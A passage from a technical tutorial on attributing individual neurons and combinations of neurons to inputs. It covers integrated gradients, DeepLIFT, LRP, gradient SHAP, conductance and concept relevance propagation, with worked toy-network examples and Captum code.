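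Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, suggest choosing a baseline by asking what we want to measure differences against. For handwritten digits they used a black image, which matches the background. For DNA sequences they sometimes shuffled each sequence several times, used the shuffled versions as baselines, and averaged the results. Averaging over several baselines also works for a neuron with no obvious neutral input, although the attributions then explain the difference from the neuron's average value on those baselines.

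Software often uses zero as the default baseline, but zero does not always mean black. Many image classifiers receive pixels with the average colour subtracted, so an input of zeros is close to mid-grey. Text is a bigger problem because tokens enter the model as identification numbers. Halfway between token 400 and token 0 is token 200, which may be an unrelated word. The path should therefore run between the vectors that encode the tokens. The usual baseline is then a vector of zeros, which corresponds to no actual word. Sundararajan and colleagues explain that this baseline works because training tends to give unimportant words short vectors.

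### A neuron with a threshold

Even with the target and baseline fixed, different methods can give different answers. Consider a neuron that stays inactive until its inputs add up to more than 2:

$$h = \max(0,\ x_1 + x_2 - 2)$$

At the input (2, 1), the neuron's activation is 1. The gradient there is (1, 1), so gradient × input gives (2, 1). These shares add up to 3, but they should add up to 1, the change in activation from the baseline (0, 0), where the neuron is inactive.

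The line from the baseline passes through the points $(2\alpha, \alpha)$, where the pre-activation is $3\alpha - 2$. The neuron becomes active at $\alpha = 2/3$, so the gradient is (0, 0) for the first two thirds of the line and (1, 1) for the last third. Multiplying the average gradient, (1/3, 1/3), by the changes in the inputs gives integrated gradients of (2/3, 1/3), which add up to 1.

Gradient × input gives (2, 1), which is the correct attribution for the pre-activation but not for the activation. The pre-activation rises by 3, from −2 at the baseline to 1 at the input. Gradient × input attributes all of this rise to the inputs, including the part below the threshold, which has no effect on the activation.

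The gradient × input map also jumps at the neuron's threshold. At (2, 0), the neuron is inactive and the attributions are (0, 0). At (2, 0.01), the activation is 0.01, but the attributions are (2, 0.01). Integrated gradients gives about (0.00995, 0.00005), which adds up to the activation of 0.01.

A computer approximates the average gradient by sampling points along the line. The formula in Sundararajan and colleagues' paper uses $m$ evenly spaced points, ending at the input itself. For the threshold neuron it gives these results:

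| Steps, $m$ | Attributions | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 3 |
| 10 | (0.8, 0.4) | 1.2 |
| 20 | (0.7, 0.35) | 1.05 |
| 50 | (0.68, 0.34) | 1.02 |
| Exact | (0.667, 0.333) | 1 |

In every row $x_1$ gets twice as much as $x_2$, so all five maps would look identical after the usual rescaling of colours, and the error shows only in the sum. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking the sum every time and increasing the number of steps if it is too far off. They found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to come within 5%, although they used 100 to 1,000 for a highly nonlinear translation model.

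If the gap remains after we add more steps, the target may be discontinuous, or we may have computed its value in the wrong layer or at the wrong baseline. Even a correct sum doesn't determine how the total is divided among the inputs. The Shapley–Shubik method, for example, gives each input one half here.

### Choosing a method

Gradient × input and integrated gradients are two of several attribution methods. This table shows what the common methods give for the threshold neuron at (2, 1), with a baseline of zero for methods that use one.

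| Method | Attributions | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 1) | 2 |
| Gradient × input | (2, 1) | 3 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation, basic rule | (2, 1) | 3 |
| Integrated gradients | (2/3, 1/3) | 1 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | (2/3, 1/3) | 1 |
| Gradient SHAP | (2/3, 1/3) on average | 1 on average |
| Ablation of each input | (1, 1) | 2 |

The plain gradient requires only one backward pass through the network. It is the right choice for finding which small changes to the input would alter the neuron's current value, but it is of little use for explaining how the neuron reached that value.

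Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje proposed **DeepLIFT**, which also needs only one backward pass. It runs the network on the input and on the baseline, and records how much each neuron changes. The Rescale rule then gives each nonlinear function a multiplier, the change in its output divided by the change in its input. In the threshold neuron, the pre-activation rises by 3 and the activation by 1, so the multiplier is 1/3. Multiplying the pre-activation's attributions of (2, 1) by 1/3 gives the activation's attributions, (2/3, 1/3). In deeper networks, DeepLIFT combines the multipliers from layer to layer, much as the chain rule combines gradients.

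For a neuron in the first hidden layer, the Rescale rule always agrees with integrated gradients, because the average slope of a function between two points is the change in its output divided by the change in its input. In deeper layers they can differ. Sundararajan and colleagues object that DeepLIFT's answer depends on how a network computes a function, even when the function itself is the same. These two neurons have equal values for every input:

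$$f = \max\big(0,\ \max(0, x_1) - 1 - \max(0, x_2)\big)$$
$$g = \max\big(0,\ \max(0, x_1 - 1) - \max(0, x_2)\big)$$

At (3, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both $f$ and $g$. The Rescale rule gives (1.5, −0.5) for $f$ but (2, −1) for $g$, although both attributions add up to 1.

Captum's documentation describes DeepLIFT and integrated gradients as comparable in quality and recommends DeepLIFT for large datasets because it is much faster. Their attributions match to four decimal places in the example on Captum's *Model Interpretability for PyTorch* page, but they had to match because the model has only one hidden layer, followed by a weighted sum. For a few neurons deep in a network, integrated gradients is usually worth the extra computation.

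**Gradient SHAP.** This method picks a random baseline from a set and a random point on the line from that baseline to the input, computes the gradient there, and multiplies it by the change in each feature. It averages the results over many samples. The method suits neurons that need several baselines, but Captum takes only five samples by default. With a single zero baseline, each sample for the threshold neuron gives (2, 1) with a probability of one third and (0, 0) otherwise. There is a 13% chance that all five samples give zero and the map is blank. The attributions can add up to values such as 0, 0.6 or 1.2, but never to 1.

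**Ablation of input features.** Replacing $x_1$ or $x_2$ with zero switches the threshold neuron off, so each input gets an attribution of 1. Ablation shows that the neuron needs both inputs, but does not divide its activation between them. Captum's implementation doesn't compute gradients, so it also works for discontinuous targets. But it requires a separate run of the network for each feature, and a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 input values. Grouping the pixels into squares of 16 × 16 reduces this to 196 runs. Captum then assigns the effect of removing a whole square to every value in it, so summing the attribution map counts each effect many times. Ablation can also miss inputs that duplicate each other, as it can duplicate neurons.

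**Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP).** LRP starts with the target's value and passes it back through the layers in proportion to what each input added to the next neuron's pre-activation. The threshold neuron's pre-activation is the sum of 2 from $x_1$, 1 from $x_2$ and −2 from the bias, so the basic rule assigns (2, 1) to the inputs and −2 to the bias.

This equals gradient × input, as *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) shows for networks with piecewise linear activation functions, like ReLU. The same paper adds that LRP and DeepLIFT give similar results when all biases and baseline values are zero. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) mentions only two conditions for the methods to coincide, a zero baseline and activation functions that pass through the origin. The threshold neuron meets both conditions, but the methods still give different answers for it,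 so the biases matter. Other LRP rules may divide the activation differently, so "LRP" doesn't fully specify a method unless the rule is named.

### One neuron in Captum

The following code builds the small network and attributes both values of $h_3$. Captum counts from zero, so the index of $h_3$ is 2.

```python
import torch
from torch import nn
from captum.attr import NeuronIntegratedGradients

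model = nn.Sequential(
    nn.Linear(2, 3, bias=False),
    nn.ReLU(),
    nn.Linear(3, 1, bias=False),
)
with torch.no_grad():
    model[0].weight.copy_(torch.tensor([[2., 1.], [-1., 3.], [-1., 1.]]))
    model[2].weight.copy_(torch.tensor([[1., -2., 3.]]))

x = torch.tensor([[2., 1.]])
base = torch.zeros_like(x)
nig = NeuronIntegratedGradients(model, model[1])   # the ReLU layer

act = nig.attribute(x, neuron_selector=2, baselines=base)    # (0, 0)
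pre = nig.attribute(x, neuron_selector=2, baselines=base,
                    attribute_to_neuron_input=True)          # (-2, 1)

# Completeness check for the pre-activation
change = model[0](x)[0, 2] - model[0](base)[0, 2]            # -1
print(pre.sum() - change)                                    # close to 0
```

In a convolutional layer, `neuron_selector` is three numbers, such as (4, 1, 2). It can also be a range of neurons or a function that combines neurons.

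By default, Captum attributes the output of the chosen layer. Here that layer is the ReLU, so setting `attribute_to_neuron_input=True` selects the pre-activation. If we chose the linear layer `model[0]` instead, its output would already be the pre-activation, and setting the option would wrongly select the layer's input.

Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and ablation use zeros if we leave out `baselines`, but Captum's gradient SHAP requires them. Integrated gradients uses 50 unevenly spaced steps by default, and the attributions for the threshold neuron add up to about 1.04. Unlike the version for model outputs, the neuron version can't return the completeness error, so the code has to check it separately. The check also fails if we set `multiply_by_inputs=False`, because Captum then returns the average gradient.

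Captum offers neuron versions of all the methods in the table except gradient × input and LRP. Meta AI (2021) announced two versions of LRP for Captum, one for inputs and one for layers, both of which start from the model's output score. To apply LRP to a hidden neuron, we can build a shorter model that ends at the neuron's layer and treat the neuron as its output.

TruLens has different defaults. According to TruLens' *Attribution Methods*, the `InputAttribution` class multiplies the gradient at a single point by the input, which gives (2, 1) for the threshold neuron. Computing integrated gradients requires choosing the straight line from a baseline instead of the single point.

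Some older Captum code and advice is out of date. According to the release notes collected in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of captum*, version 0.3.0 replaced the argument `neuron_index` with `neuron_selector`. The notes for version 0.5.0 also said that DeepLIFT, guided backpropagation and deconvolution would stop supporting attribution to a neuron's output in version 0.6.0. But the current documentation still lists attribution to the output as the default for all three, and Captum's source code for DeepLIFT contains no deprecation warning.

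The examples in the documentation also need checking. The one for gradient SHAP uses an argument, `neuron_ind`, that the function does not accept. On the project's PyPI page for version 0.9.0, an example described as analysing "the first neuron" passes `neuron_selector=1`, which selects the second. In the printed result, the middle input gets an attribution of exactly zero for both test inputs. This confirms the mistake, because that input has a weight of 0 in the second neuron and −3 in the first.

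## Combining several neurons into one target

One neuron is often too narrow a target. A channel spans hundreds of positions, several neurons may respond to the same thing, and an encoder may have no single neuron with an obvious meaning. The methods in the previous section also work on a combination of neurons, but the attributions depend on the rule used to combine the neurons. Changing the rule can flip the sign of an input feature's attribution.

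### Sums and averages

The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. Integrated gradients only averages and rescales gradients, so it preserves sums too. For any fixed weights $c_j$,

$$\mathrm{IG}_i\Big(\sum_j c_j h_j\Big) = \sum_j c_j\,\mathrm{IG}_i(h_j)$$

Methods with this property are called linear. In the small network, with input (2, 1) and baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients gives (4, 1) for $h_1$, (−2, 3) for $h_2$ and (0, 0) for $h_3$. The attribution of $h_1 + h_2 + h_3$ is therefore (2, 4), which adds up to 6, the sum of the activations. Averaging the neurons instead of summing them divides both attributions by 3, so the maps for the sum and the average look identical after the usual rescaling of colours.

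Attributing the sum of 1,000 neurons takes about as long as attributing one. Computing a separate map for each neuron takes longer but is more useful, because we can later add the maps with any weights we like, and we can't recover them from the map of the sum.

*Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) lists the plain gradient, integrated gradients, gradient SHAP and DeepLIFT as linear. Ablation of input features is also linear. Guided backpropagation and deconvolution are not, because they discard negative values in the backward pass. Suppose two neurons send signals of 1 and −3 back to the same earlier neuron. If we attribute each neuron separately, the first signal stays 1 and the second becomes 0, for a total of 1. If we attribute their sum, the combined signal is −2, which becomes 0. Even with a linear method, the maps no longer add up if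 we take absolute values or rescale each map before adding them.

### Channels, groups, maximums and norms

Summing a channel over all its positions removes the need to choose a position for each image. The map can then cover the whole image instead of one neuron's receptive field. But many weak responses can outweigh a strong one, whether the channel is summed or averaged. In a channel of 32 × 32 positions, a single activation of 10 contributes less to the sum than 1,023 activations of 0.05, which total about 51.

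The attribution of a maximum can differ from that of the neuron with the largest value. Take two neurons, $a = \max(0, x_1)$ and $b = \max(0, 3x_2 - 1)$. At the input (1, 1), $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 2, so the maximum is $b$. But $a$ is larger along the first half of the straight line from (0, 0) to the input. Integrated gradients therefore gives (0.5, 1.5) for the maximum, compared with (0, 2) for $b$ alone. Input $x_1$ gets a quarter of the maximum's total attribution although $b$ does not depend on it. To explain the neuron with the largest value, we should find it at the actual input and then attribute that neuron alone.

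The norm, or length, of a layer is the square root of the sum of its squared activations. In the small network it is $\sqrt{26}$, or about 5.10, and the norm's attributions to the inputs are (3.53, 1.57). Taking the norm of each input's attributions across the separate maps gives (4.47, 3.16) instead. Those figures measure how much each input moved the neurons in either direction, and they don't add up to the layer's norm.

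For a group of neurons, such as the ten with the highest conductance, a sum shows which inputs raised or lowered the group's total. Summing works well when the neurons respond to similar things. It would be a poor choice for VGG16's two most influential "sports car" units because it would merge the wheel and the side of the car into one map.

### Three ways to weight a layer

Summing over a whole layer requires choosing a weight for each neuron, even if every weight is 1. The following table compares three choices of weights for the small network.

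| Target | Weights on $h_1, h_2, h_3$ | Value | Attribution to $x_1, x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 1, 1, 1 | 6 | (2, 4) |
| Weighted by activation | 5, 1, 0 | 26 | (18, 8) |
| Weighted by effect on the output | 1, −2, 3 | 3 | (8, −5) |

The activation-weighted total is the squared length of the list of activations, 5² + 1² + 0² = 26. The last row is the attribution of the output $y$, because $y$ is exactly this weighted sum.

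The sign of the attribution to $x_2$, which contributes 1 to $h_1$ and 3 to $h_2$, depends on the target. The plain sum gives $x_2$ a total of 4, so it appears to be the more important input. Weighting by activation counts the contribution to $h_1$ five times, which raises the total to 8, but $x_1$ gains more and overtakes it. For the output, $h_2$ has a weight of −2, so $x_2$ gets 1 − 6 = −5. A map of the plain sum would therefore highlight $x_2$ as the main reason for the layer's activity, although $x_2$ lowered the output.

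Opposite attributions can also cancel. Input $x_1$ contributes 4 to $h_1$ and −2 to $h_2$. If we explain $h_1 + 2h_2$, the attribution to $x_1$ is exactly zero, and a map would leave $x_1$ blank even though it strongly affects both neurons. Checking completeness doesn't reveal this, because $x_2$ gets 7, the target's full value. We need separate maps for $h_1$ and $h_2$ to see the cancellation.

Neurons with large activations can dominate a sum for no good reason. Suppose we multiply $h_1$ by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10. The new network gives the same output for every input, but the attributions of two of the targets change:

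| Target | Original network | After rescaling $h_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (2, 4) | (38, 13) |
| Weighted by activation | (18, 8) | (1998, 503) |
| Weighted by effect on the output | (8, −5) | (8, −5) |

Weighting by activation makes the problem worse, because a neuron with large activations also gets a large weight. One remedy is to divide each neuron's activation by its typical value over a dataset before combining the neurons. Weighting by the effect on the output doesn't need this correction, but it requires an output to explain.

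### Changing the axes

We can also describe the same layer with different numbers. Replace $h_1$ and $h_2$ with

$$u = \frac{h_1 + h_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad v = \frac{h_1 - h_2}{\sqrt 2}$$

This rotates the axes by 45 degrees and reflects one of them. The change loses no information, and a later layer could undo it. The attribution of $u$ is about (1.41, 2.83) and that of $v$ is about (4.24, −1.41).

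The plain sum of $u$, $v$ and $h_3$ has an attribution of about (5.66, 1.41), compared with (2, 4) before, because $u + v$ equals $\sqrt 2\,h_1$ and the target no longer includes $h_2$. The activation-weighted sum stays the same. At this input $u$ is about 4.24 and $v$ about 2.83, and weighting their attributions by these values gives (6, 12) + (12, −4) = (18, 8).

Crabbé and van der Schaar prove that this holds for every rotation, reflection or reordering of the axes. These changes alter the weights and the neurons together, so the weighted sum stays the same. The result doesn't cover stretching an axis, as the rescaled network shows.

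A hidden ReLU layer has natural axes because ReLU acts on each neuron separately. But an encoder's last layer often has no nonlinear function, and if a linear layer follows it, training could have produced a rotated version that works just as well. A plain sum of the neurons would then depend on which version training produced.

### Explaining an encoder without labels

Encoders are the case that Crabbé and van der Schaar had in mind. Let $f(x)$ be the list of numbers that an encoder produces for input $x$, its representation of $x$. Their target is

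$$g_x(\tilde x) = \langle f(x), f(\tilde x)\rangle = \sum_j f_j(x)\, f_j(\tilde x)$$

The activation-weighted sum keeps the weights $f_j(x)$ fixed at their values for the original input while the attribution method varies $\tilde x$. If an encoder's unit has a negative value at the original input, its weight is negative too, so an input feature that pushes the unit further below zero gets a positive attribution.

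If the attribution method is linear and complete, the attributions add up to

$$\sum_i b_i = \lVert f(x)\rVert^2 - b_0$$

For integrated gradients, $b_0 = \langle f(x), f(x')\rangle$, where $x'$ is the baseline. The squared length $\lVert f(\tilde x)\rVert^2$ is a different target, because its weights also change along the line. Both targets give (18, 8) in the small network, but only because its activations all grow in proportion from zero. If the baseline's activations were (1, 0, 0), the attributions would add up to 26 − 5 = 21 with fixed weights and 26 − 1 = 25 for the squared length.

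The argument for weighting neurons by activation is that inactive neurons should contribute nothing and strongly active ones should contribute most. This is reasonable when nothing else is known about the neurons, but it assumes that activation indicates importance. In the VGG16 and Inception experiments, activation was a poor guide to which neurons mattered for a class.

Crabbé and van der Schaar tested the target on three encoders, which represented handwritten digits as four numbers, heartbeat recordings as 64, and small colour photographs as 512. They replaced the most important pixels or time steps with those from a baseline and measured how far the representation moved. The baseline was a black image for the digits, an average normal heartbeat for the recordings, and a blurred copy for each photograph. The first few replacements moved the representation sharply, and later ones had less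 effect. Replacing pixels or time steps at random moved it much less. Integrated gradients did best on all three encoders.

On the digits, they also removed the highest-scoring pixels from the dataset and trained a new model on what was left. The new model's error rose more than it did after random removal. This is useful evidence, since the masked images in the first test may look unlike anything the encoder saw in training. But random removal is a weak baseline, and beating it doesn't show that weighting by activation is better than a plain sum.

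Encoders can also be compared by their whole-layer maps, which avoids the difficulty of matching units across networks. For networks trained to reconstruct digits, remove noise from them, fill in missing pixels or classify them, the correlations between maps ranged from 0.31 to 0.44. The classifier's maps were no more unusual than the others. The same paper found the maps of single units hard to interpret.

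### Similarity between two inputs

The label-free target compares an input with itself. With a second input $x'$, the same product $\langle f(x), f(x')\rangle$ measures how similar the two representations are. Image and text search often rank results by this similarity.

Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, divide this similarity among pairs of input features, one from each input. Their method, BiLRP, computes an LRP map of every unit for both inputs. For each pair of features, it multiplies the two attributions for each unit and adds up the products:

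$$R_{ii'} = \sum_m R_{im}\,R'_{i'm}$$

Take the small network's inputs (2, 1) and (1, 2), whose activations are (5, 1, 0) and (4, 5, 1). Their similarity is 20 + 5 + 0 = 25, which LRP's basic rule divides as follows:

| | $x'_1 = 1$ | $x'_2 = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1 = 2$ | 10 | −4 |
| $x_2 = 1$ | −1 | 20 |

Most of the similarity comes from the two values of $x_2$. The rows add up to 6 and 19, which are the attributions we get if we hold the second input's activations fixed and explain only the first input. An ordinary map would show these two totals, but not which features of the two inputs match.

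The entries add up to the full similarity because the network has no biases, which BiLRP's completeness result requires. The method needs a pair of maps for every unit. For VGG16, Eberle and colleagues reduced the last convolutional block's output to 100 random combinations, which they found detailed enough.

BiLRP was tested on a network trained to count matching digits in two six-digit sequences, where the correct explanation is known. A version that gives extra weight to positive contributions came closer to the correct pairs than the basic rule did. On VGG16, its maps showed unexpected matches, such as a horse's muzzle with a sheep's head. In a football video, part of the similarity between frames came from a corner flag that hadn't moved, so a high similarity score didn't show that the network had recognised the moving player.

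The maps showed that similarity in the last block relied on small areas such as the eyes or nose, while similarity in the third block used more of the face. Eberle and colleagues therefore suspected that the last block had lost details needed to tell people apart. They tested this on a dataset of 605 people, where a simple classifier identified 62% of faces from the third block's activations and 19% from the last block's.

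Later work applied the idea to text. *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models* (2024) adapts LRP's rules to transformers, the networks behind current language models. The survey *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025) describes a related method that replaces the LRP maps with gradients averaged along a path.

### Similarity to a group of examples

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Corpus Attribution for Explaining Representations*, object that comparing an input with itself answers only one question. The resulting map may highlight pixels that make a dog photograph different from random noise, which says little about dogs. Their target, COCOA, compares the input with a set of examples, the corpus $C$, and subtracts its similarity to a contrasting set, the foil $F$:

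$$T(x) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} s(x, c) - \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{v \in F} s(x, v)$$

Here $s$ is the cosine similarity, the product $\langle f(x), f(c)\rangle$ divided by the lengths of both representations. Dividing by length prevents examples with large activations from dominating. But the target is then no longer a fixed weighted sum of units, so we can't compute its attribution by adding the units' maps. The cosine is also undefined when all activations are zero, which rules out the small network's baseline of (0, 0).

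To test the maps, Lin and colleagues inserted pixels into a blurred image in order of attribution and recorded the probability that a classifier trained on the representations assigned to the corpus's class. The table shows this probability averaged over the whole insertion, for maps made with integrated gradients. In the first three numeric columns, the image belongs to the same class as the corpus.

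| Target | ImageNet photographs | CIFAR-10 photographs | X-rays | X-rays, other class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.269 | 0.329 | 0.624 | 0.406 |
| Similarity to itself | 0.362 | 0.403 | 0.631 | 0.394 |
| Corpus only | 0.377 | 0.355 | 0.653 | 0.609 |
| Corpus minus foil | 0.422 | 0.386 | 0.807 | 0.647 |

The foil improved the result in every column, but on CIFAR-10, similarity to the image itself did slightly better than COCOA. The advantage of choosing a corpus is clearest in the last column, where the task is to find which pixels make a normal X-ray resemble abnormal ones. There, similarity to the X-ray itself did no better than a random order.

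The corpus can even be a caption. CLIP, a model with an image encoder and a text encoder, places matching pictures and captions close together. Lin and colleagues used "This is a photo of a P" as the corpus, with different words for P, and produced separate maps for the bicycle and the car in one picture. The method can't explain a concept that the model hasn't learned, but the software may still produce a map because the target still has a value.

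### Directions and concept vectors

The weights in any fixed weighted sum of a layer's neurons define a direction. The plain sum uses the direction (1, 1, 1), and the small network's output uses (1, −2, 3). Researchers often look for a direction that matches a concept, because a layer can represent a concept across many neurons. A common method is to train a linear probe, a classifier that detects the concept from the layer's activations. The probe's weights form the concept vector. The probe's constant term has no effect on integrated gradients, because it cancels between the input and the baseline.

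Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, used probe scores as targets in two small language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. In one example, a prompt quotes a toxic message in a harassment report, and the model may continue with a harmless word such as "removed". Attributing the toxicity probe's score can explain how the model recognised the toxicity, which attributing that word doesn't.

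For each prompt, they built one attribution graph for the probe score and another for the predicted next token, and then removed features that appeared in only one graph or in both. These are the results for Gemma:

| Features removed | Toxicity score | Prediction changed | Truthfulness score | Prediction changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% | 41.9 | 0% |
| Only in the probe's graph | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
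| Only in the token's graph | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| In both graphs | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

For toxicity, the two targets clearly pick out some features with different effects. But the last row shows that the shared features matter at least as much to the probe score, although Palit and colleagues call the separation clean. For truthfulness, the shared features matter far more. In Llama, removing the features found only in the truthfulness probe's graph left the probe's score almost unchanged.

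*DePass* (2025) splits a language model's hidden state, the list of numbers at one token position, into a separate list for each input token. Projecting each list onto a direction gives that token's attribution. The same decomposition can therefore be reused for many directions, much as stored maps of separate neurons can be reused for many weighted sums.

### Units of a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder finds directions without labels. It is a small network trained to reconstruct a layer's activations from a much longer list of units, with only a few active at a time. The aim is for each unit to respond to one concept. A typical unit computes

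$$z = \max(0,\ w \cdot h + b)$$

so it is a direction followed by a threshold, and the choice between pre-activation and activation returns. In the small network, the direction $h_1 - h_2$ has an attribution of (6, −2). A unit $z = \max(0, h_1 - h_2 - 2)$ is active only for the second half of the line from the baseline, so its activation of 2 has an attribution of (3, −1).

Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, attributed such units to the image patches in a CLIP model. Because this model uses attention, the evidence for a unit may lie outside the patches where it is most active, which are the ones people usually look at to interpret it. One unit, which they labelled "Despair", was most active on a patch of floor, but they attributed its activity to spilled pills elsewhere in the image.

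They checked the maps by inserting patches into a blank image. Patches chosen by attribution restored more of a unit's activation than patches where the unit was most active. A version of LRP adapted to attention did better than integrated gradients. They also inspected 100 units in each layer. For about 14% of units in layer 22, the activation and the evidence for it were in different places, but this was rare in the first eight layers. They made these judgements by eye and describe them as subjective.

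Two other papers use these units differently. *SCALAR* (2025) measures connections between two sparse autoencoders in small language models. It runs integrated gradients once for each unit in the later autoencoder, attributing that unit to the units in the earlier one. It then takes the root mean square of the attributions over 576 samples, so that positive and negative values don't cancel. It approximates each integral with five steps, well below the usual range. *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability* (2026), a study of language models for clinical neuroscience, passes the attributions of the most important autoencoder units back to the input tokens. This combines several units into one map, so a token's positive attribution for one unit can still cancel its negative attribution for another.

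### Combining neurons in Captum

The following code continues the example from the previous section.

```python
# A slice gives one map, for the sum of the neurons
total = nig.attribute(x, neuron_selector=(slice(0, 3),),
                      baselines=base)                        # (2, 4)

# Separate maps need a loop: (4, 1), (-2, 3) and (0, 0)
maps = [nig.attribute(x, neuron_selector=j, baselines=base)
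        for j in range(3)]

# Activation-weighted sum, with the weights fixed at x
h = model[:2](x).detach()
weighted = nig.attribute(x, baselines=base,
    neuron_selector=lambda a: (a * h).sum(dim=1))            # (18, 8)
```

In the first call, Captum returns the attribution of the sum of the neurons in the slice. People often expect a separate attribution for each neuron, and you can't detect the mistake from the output because it has the same shape as the map of a single neuron. In a convolutional layer, `(4, slice(None), slice(None))` likewise gives one map for the whole of channel 4.

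A function can combine neurons in any other way, as long as it returns one number per input. The last call works for one input at a time, because `h` has a single row of weights.

The documentation suggests, among other things, summing the neurons whose activations fall in a particular range. With integrated gradients, this can break completeness. If the function adds up only activations above 2, the small network's target jumps from 0 to 2 partway along the line, when $h_1$ passes 2. The gradient does not include the jump, so the attributions, (2.4, 0.6), add up to 3 instead of 5. It is safer to select the neurons by their activations at the actual input and keep that selection fixed.

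Neuron Conductance is an exception. According to its documentation, a function should select only one neuron, but Captum's source code just issues a warning and continues if the function combines several. Conductance multiplies two gradients at each step, and if the function adds the neurons, the code adds each set of gradients before multiplying them. For the small network, the output's gradients sum to 1 − 2 + 3 = 2, and the result is about 2 × (2, 4) = (4, 8). Computing each neuron's conductance separately and adding the results gives the correct total, (8, −5).

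## Linking a neuron's attribution to the model's output

A neuron's attribution shows which inputs drove the neuron. The attribution is the same whether the neuron raises the predicted class's score, lowers it or has no effect on it. To explain the neuron's role in producing the output, we have to combine its attribution with a measure of how later layers used the neuron.

### From output to neuron to input

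The obvious procedure has two steps. We attribute the output to the neurons of a layer and keep those with the largest shares, positive or negative. We then attribute each of these neurons to the input and rescale its map so that it adds up to the neuron's share of the output. If $R_j$ is the share of neuron $j$, the combined map is

$$M_i = \sum_j \frac{R_j}{h_j(x) - h_j(x')}\,\mathrm{IG}_i(h_j)$$

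In the small network, with input (2, 1) and baseline (0, 0), $h_1$ has a share and an activation of 5 each, so its map of (4, 1) is unchanged. Neuron $h_2$ has a share of −2 and an activation of 1, so its map of (−2, 3) becomes (4, −6). The two maps add up to (8, −5), the attribution of the output $y$.

The procedure is exact here because each neuron's effect on $y$ stays constant along the line, which deeper networks don't guarantee.

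### A neuron the procedure gets wrong

Consider a network with one hidden neuron and one output:

$$h = \min(2x_1,\ 1) + \max(0,\ 2x_2 - 1), \qquad y = \max(0,\ h - 1)$$

The input is (1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0). Input $x_1$ stops affecting the neuron once it reaches 0.5, and $x_2$ affects it only above 0.5. On the straight line from baseline to input, they take turns:

| Part of the line | Input that raises $h$ | Value of $h$ | Value of $y$ |
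|---|---|---|---|
| First half | $x_1$ | rises from 0 to 1 | stays at 0 |
| Second half | $x_2$ | rises from 1 to 2 | rises from 0 to 1 |

Each input raises the neuron by 1, so the neuron's attribution is (1, 1). The output $y$ depends only on $h$, so the neuron's share of the output is the full 1. Splitting that share between the inputs in proportion to the neuron's attribution gives (0.5, 0.5).

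The conductance that Dhamdhere and colleagues define for each input feature gives (0, 1). At every point on the line, it multiplies the output's gradient with respect to the neuron by the neuron's gradient with respect to the input, then averages the products. In the first half of the line the output doesn't respond to the neuron, and in the second half the neuron doesn't respond to $x_1$, so the product for $x_1$ is zero throughout. The two-step procedure averages the gradients separately, so it ignores whether they are nonzero at the same points. It agrees with conductance if either gradient is constant along the line.

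The answer (0.5, 0.5) describes what built up the neuron's value, including the part below the threshold that had no effect on $y$. The answer (0, 1) describes which input was raising the neuron's value while the output was rising. Neither implies that $y$ would be the same without $x_1$, since setting $x_1$ to zero lowers $h$ to 1 and $y$ to 0. Conductance gives $x_1$ nothing only because, along the straight line, $x_1$ makes its full contribution to $h$ before $y$ starts to rise. On a path that raised $x_2$ first and $x_1$ afterwards, conductance would attribute the whole 1 to $x_1$.

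Conductance is still better if we want the maps of a layer's neurons to add up to the integrated gradients of the output, which are also (0, 1) here. We can't detect the problem by checking the sum, since both answers add up to 1.

The procedure can also fail when a neuron's value barely changes from the baseline. Suppose a neuron has attributions of 5 and −4.9, which add up to 0.1, and its share of the output is 1. Rescaling turns the attributions into 50 and −49, and greatly amplifies small errors in them.

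Dhamdhere and colleagues used conductance to draw their maps, scaling each pixel by how much it contributed to the class score through a given filter. One filter in an early layer of Inception highlighted glare in photographs, and a filter in a later layer highlighted red regions. Each filter had high conductance on several images, including some with different labels.

### Sending relevance back through one channel

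Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, build the link into the backward pass. Their method, CRP, runs layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) from the score of one class. A neuron $j$ with relevance $R_j$ passes this much to neuron $i$ in the layer before it:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j$$

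where $z_{ij}$ is what neuron $i$ added to the pre-activation $z_j$. When the pass reaches the chosen layer, CRP sets the relevance of every channel to zero except the one we want to explain. The rest of the pass continues as usual, so the map shows only the relevance that went through that channel.

In the small network, the pass starts with 3 at $y$ and assigns 5, −2 and 0 to the hidden neurons. If we keep only $h_2$, its −2 goes back to the inputs. The pre-activation of $h_2$ is 1, the sum of −2 from $x_1$ and 3 from $x_2$, so $x_1$ gets 4 and $x_2$ gets −6, the same as with conductance.

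The fractions $z_{ij}/z_j$ don't depend on how much relevance arrives. For a single neuron, the CRP map is therefore the neuron's own LRP map multiplied by a constant, and CRP is a form of the two-step procedure. But each position in a whole channel has its own relevance, so the channel's map can leave out places where the channel is active but the model didn't use it.

Achtibat and colleagues applied CRP to a photograph of a northern flicker, a spotted woodpecker. The ordinary map highlighted mostly the head. The separate maps placed "red spot" and "black eyes" channels on the head and two "dots" channels on the body. The dotted texture was the most relevant feature for the prediction. The researchers named the channels by interpreting example images.

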